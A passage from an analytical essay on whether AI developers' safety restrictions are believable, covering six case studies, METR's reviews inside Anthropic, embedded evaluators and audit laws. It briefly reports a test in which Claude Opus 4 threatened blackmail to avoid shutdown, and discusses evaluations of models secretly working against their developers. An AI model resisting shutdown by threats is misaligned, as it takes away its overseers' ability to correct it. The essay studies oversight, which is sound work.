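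It also suggests how much weight to give Anthropic's long record of caution. Five profitable restrictions would together move an observer from 50% to 66%, less than one costly restriction would. Even 66% is generous, because it assumes the five are independent evidence. They should count for less if the same wish for publicity could explain them all.

A developer's sincerity is weak evidence of how large the danger is. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei "aren't faking it", based on his years of weighing what companies say. He may well be right, but sincere people can still exaggerate. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 had threatened to blackmail a fictional user who planned to shut it down. According to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, most news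 coverage failed to stress that the researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had tried repeatedly. Aengus Lynch, who led the study, wanted to educate people with a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible". In July 2025, AISI complained that researchers often exaggerate what such tests show. Lynch's explanation suggests real concern, but it also suggests why readers should be careful about inferring the size of the danger from the demonstration.

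### The six cases side by side

The table condenses the six case sections. Its last column covers what people have learned so far about either the danger or the restriction.

| Case | Evidence published | Cost to the developer | Gain to the developer | What outsiders could see | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | A paper, a small model and hand-picked samples | Goodwill among researchers | Publicity and job applicants | Not the full model, until two students copied it | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
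| Biological-weapons safeguards, 2025 and 2026 | Test scores, without dangerous details | Extra computing and blocked customers | A reputation for caution | Refusals, but not the danger behind them | A trial found no clear help for novices but could not rule out a doubling |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Examples at launch; an error rate six weeks later | About two months of general sales | Publicity and close ties with large software buyers | AISI's tests and the flaws that maintainers had fixed | Nine in ten serious findings were real; a rival caught up with the April version by May |
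| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Tests in a system card | Angry users, then 18 days offline by government order | An earlier launch and possibly slower rivals | Blocked topics, but not the limit on AI development | Anthropic apologised for hiding the limit and later cut biology blocks by about 85% |
| Open-weight models and distillation, 2025 and 2026 | An espionage report without technical traces | Little so far | Possibly less competition from cheap models | Essays and bills, but not private lobbying | Amodei opposed a ban; the effect of his proposed tests is unclear |
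| Paused training and shelved releases, 2026 | Outside reports on the Hugging Face attack; little on Anthropic's delay | Later models, at an unknown price | Favourable publicity and better security | The attack, but not training dates or most internal tests | Too early to judge |

Mythos has the best evidence of the six cases, and Anthropic relies heavily on that evidence. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the model "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of global strategic consequence, and that biological risks may soon follow. The AISI tests and the confirmed flaws support a strong claim about hacking, but they are much weaker evidence about biology, where an attacker also has to succeed in a laboratory.

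### Five causes of distrust

The table supports a rough ranking of the factors that make people doubt a restriction, based on how many of the cases each factor appears in and how directly critics complained about it. Six cases cannot establish what causes the doubt, especially since people remember most of them because they provoked a row, and one company accounts for so many.

Gains that accompany a restriction matter most to whether people find it convincing. Every case brought the developer some benefit, and the marketing and pretext readings both begin from that benefit. The experiments on discounting are consistent with this. By contrast, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra involved an obvious loss, and several outside experts welcomed it. GPT-2 fits the pattern less well, because researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity even though it was not selling the model and had little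 to gain beyond attention and recruits. A large profit therefore isn't necessary for distrust.

The next factor is evidence that outsiders cannot check, which also affected every case to some degree but fits two of them badly. The biological-weapons safeguards of 2025 were among the hardest to verify, but they met with some praise and fairly little anger. The classifiers at that time blocked a narrow range of questions, so few people had a reason to ask for proof. Outsiders could check a good deal of what Anthropic claimed about Mythos, but confirming a danger does not rule out a commercial motive, and critics went on calling it a publicity stunt.

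Changed promises rank third and matter most for the pauses, because Anthropic had loosened its pause commitment nine months before announcing a delay. But changing a policy does not always reduce trust. A day after launching Fable 5, Anthropic stopped hiding the limit on AI development, and even critics such as Simon Willison welcomed the change. Keeping to a plan does not always build trust either. Gary Marcus treated the June release, which Anthropic had planned in April, as the last step in a publicity routine. People seem to object mainly when a change gives the developer more freedom.

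Exemptions for the developer come fourth because they caused a major dispute only once, over Fable 5's hidden limit. Few critics objected when Anthropic's staff kept using Mythos while the company withheld it from the public. The two cases differ in the danger Anthropic cited. It withheld Mythos because it feared criminal hackers, and its own researchers were not criminal hackers, but they were doing the kind of research that it limited in Fable 5. Though rare, an exemption that covers the same activity the developer calls dangerous may be the strongest evidence of pretext on this list.

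Excessive blocking ranks last. It irritates people and gives them an example anyone can understand, such as a chatbot that won't discuss mitochondria. Still, Fable 5's hidden limit caused more anger than the visible switch to a weaker model, even though the switch affected far more people. Mistaken blocks are also poor evidence about motives, because the two probabilities in the formula are nearly equal and the odds hardly change.

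A developer can do something about several of these causes alone, but it cannot make outsiders believe figures that only it has seen.

### METR's review inside Anthropic

An outside evaluator can supply some of the missing information. In the earlier example, an observer who doesn't know whether a restriction was costly arrives at 64%. That figure could rise to 80% if an evaluator confirmed a loss, or fall to 53% if the evaluator found a profit.

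The evaluator must also be believable. Suppose an evaluator approves 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Its approval multiplies the odds that a claim is true by nine, so an observer who thought the claim 50% likely to be true should now think it 90% likely. If the evaluator needs the developer's money or goodwill and so approves 60% of false claims instead of 10%, the same observer should move only to 60%. This is why it matters who pays the evaluator, who chooses it and what it may publish.

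METR's stay at Anthropic in 2026 is the most detailed example so far. METR was there to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing, headcount and AI use.

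METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate depends on which models are compared, since including models from every developer reduced the measured speedup from 1.9 to 1.4 times.

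This gives some support to the worry behind Fable 5's hidden limit. In June, Anthropic had seen no sustained doubling due to AI, but by November an outside group thought something close to one was under way. The finding does not justify hiding the limit or exempting Anthropic's staff. If anything, it strengthens Jeremy Howard's complaint about the exemption, because the acceleration METR measured was Anthropic's own.

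In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed with the company about the early warning threshold, which it thought the models had plausibly crossed by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes her view that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

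A company that exaggerated every danger would probably have said itself that it might have crossed a threshold, rather than leaving that to outsiders. This counts against a simple marketing explanation, but Anthropic may still have acted out of self-interest, since a developer may also want to avoid any duties that come with crossing a threshold. METR's willingness to disagree publicly is better evidence about METR than about Anthropic, and it makes METR's agreement on other points more credible.

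METR does not accept payment for its work and is funded by donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic did supply free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. Anthropic also chose the evaluator by inviting METR.

The rules on publication were the weak point. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. METR shared its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Readers therefore had to trust METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

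Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and he stated the commercial one openly, which Anthropic had not clearly done when it launched Fable 5. But outsiders cannot tell which passages Anthropic removed for which reason.

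Writing in a personal capacity in September, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* against relying on evaluators' verdicts alone. Financial auditors can check accounts against settled standards, but she pointed out that no settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies do not even make standard claims that an auditor could check. Her argument is persuasive for risks of this kind, because other researchers can't improve a method if they see only its result. It is less persuasive for biological weapons, where the evidence itself may be dangerous.

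Some of METR's work was not heavily redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the four companies had removed anything important to its conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under much stricter terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had seen only the company's internal report, so they had little secret material to reveal.

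### Evaluators with a desk in the office

McCandlish said that METR's study of research speed was separate from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised in September. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, so they can watch how it trains models and makes decisions instead of testing a finished model for a few days.

Amodei had said that such evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said both companies wanted strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. One source said Anthropic's position had shifted by 8 October.

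Anthropic published its terms a week later. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that it fixed beforehand, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, and METR may publicly object to those redactions. These terms are much better than those of the research speed study, which let Anthropic remove anything non-public.

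Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic put SecureBio, which is reviewing its work on chemical and biological weapons, in a tier of evaluators who need the company's approval to publish. That is unfortunate, because outsiders most need someone else's judgement on biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider rights after the review.

Faculty, Accenture's AI business, raises a different problem because its parent company has other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Faculty's work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Anthropic wrote in *An update on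 independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. A single contract would hardly make a company as large as Accenture dependent on Anthropic, but Accenture would still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy as a customer and partner.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against the company. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,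 thezvi called the four organisations good choices but thought the arrangement fell short of Sam Altman's promise to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

Staff must also feel free to talk to evaluators, because even an evaluator who works in the company's offices learns little from employees who are afraid to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed that OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Balesni also reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

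Developers can put pressure on evaluators even without a veto over their reports. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. They ended up spending six days there over three visits, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also acknowledged that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR takes no fee, but it needs access that only developers can grant, which gives it a reason to be polite.

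Embedding also cannot fix weak tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to know whether results mean much outside the test settings. But settling some of the doubts in the six cases doesn't require advanced science. An evaluator with METR's access could probably confirm when Anthropic started pretraining its next model, whether staff observed the 14-day wait and how often a classifier blocked harmless questions.

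### Audit proposals and state laws

In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and many colleagues proposed a more formal system in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define an audit as a rigorous third-party check of a developer's claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. Audits would cover the whole company, including its security and internal use of models, as well as its products. Dean Ball, who later condemned Fable 5's hidden limit, is a listed contributor, though being listed does not imply agreement with everything in the paper.

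Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest, which they recommend for frontier AI generally, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. They want the leading developers to soon reach the second level, where auditors see more and take less on trust. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and the researchers say that neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. So for now, even a good audit would not fully exclude the deception that the most suspicious critics worry about.

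The proposal only partly addresses auditors' financial dependence on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they call for urgent work on payment methods that reduce this dependence. To stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor, they suggest standard terms of engagement and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. A non-profit body with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. The public might see only a summary or a redacted report, with the full version going to company boards and, in some cases, regulators. Some contributors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could gain work from such a system, so the argument about interested parties applies to them too.

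California's SB 53 requires less. Large developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and they must report how far outside evaluators were involved with a new model. They do not have to hire an auditor. A developer that uses one chooses it, and either pays it or finds one that works for free. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the nature of each redaction as far as they can and keep the full text for five years.

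| Outside check | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of research speed | METR's donors; Anthropic supplied tokens | Anthropic | Conclusions, with any non-public evidence open to redaction |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic | Findings without a veto, apart from narrow categories |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Less than from METR; Anthropic had not settled the terms in September |
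| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Undecided, but preferably not the developer alone | The developer, under rules against shopping around | A summary or redacted report |
| California's SB 53 | The developer, if it hires anyone | The developer | The developer's own account, with redactions |

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. This gives companies slightly more reason to be truthful than in Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, where lying carries no direct penalty. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and by August 2026 Anthropic was earning that much about every eight minutes.

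Anthropic also supported New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder groups with SB 53 as transparency bills. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that such measures were no longer enough. He proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block or withdraw a model. A legal duty to test would remove the evaluators' fear of losing their invitation, at least if the law also guaranteed them access.

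In every row of the table, the developer chooses its own examiner. If Illinois, California or another state requires an audit, it could change this by having a public body appoint the auditor from an accredited list and pay it from a levy on all large developers. The auditor would then have no need to please the developer. According to Lawfare, start-ups already dispute that revenue thresholds spare them the burden of such laws, so the levy would need careful design. Anthropic's critics could test its sincerity by watching whether it supported an auditor that it could neither choose nor dismiss.
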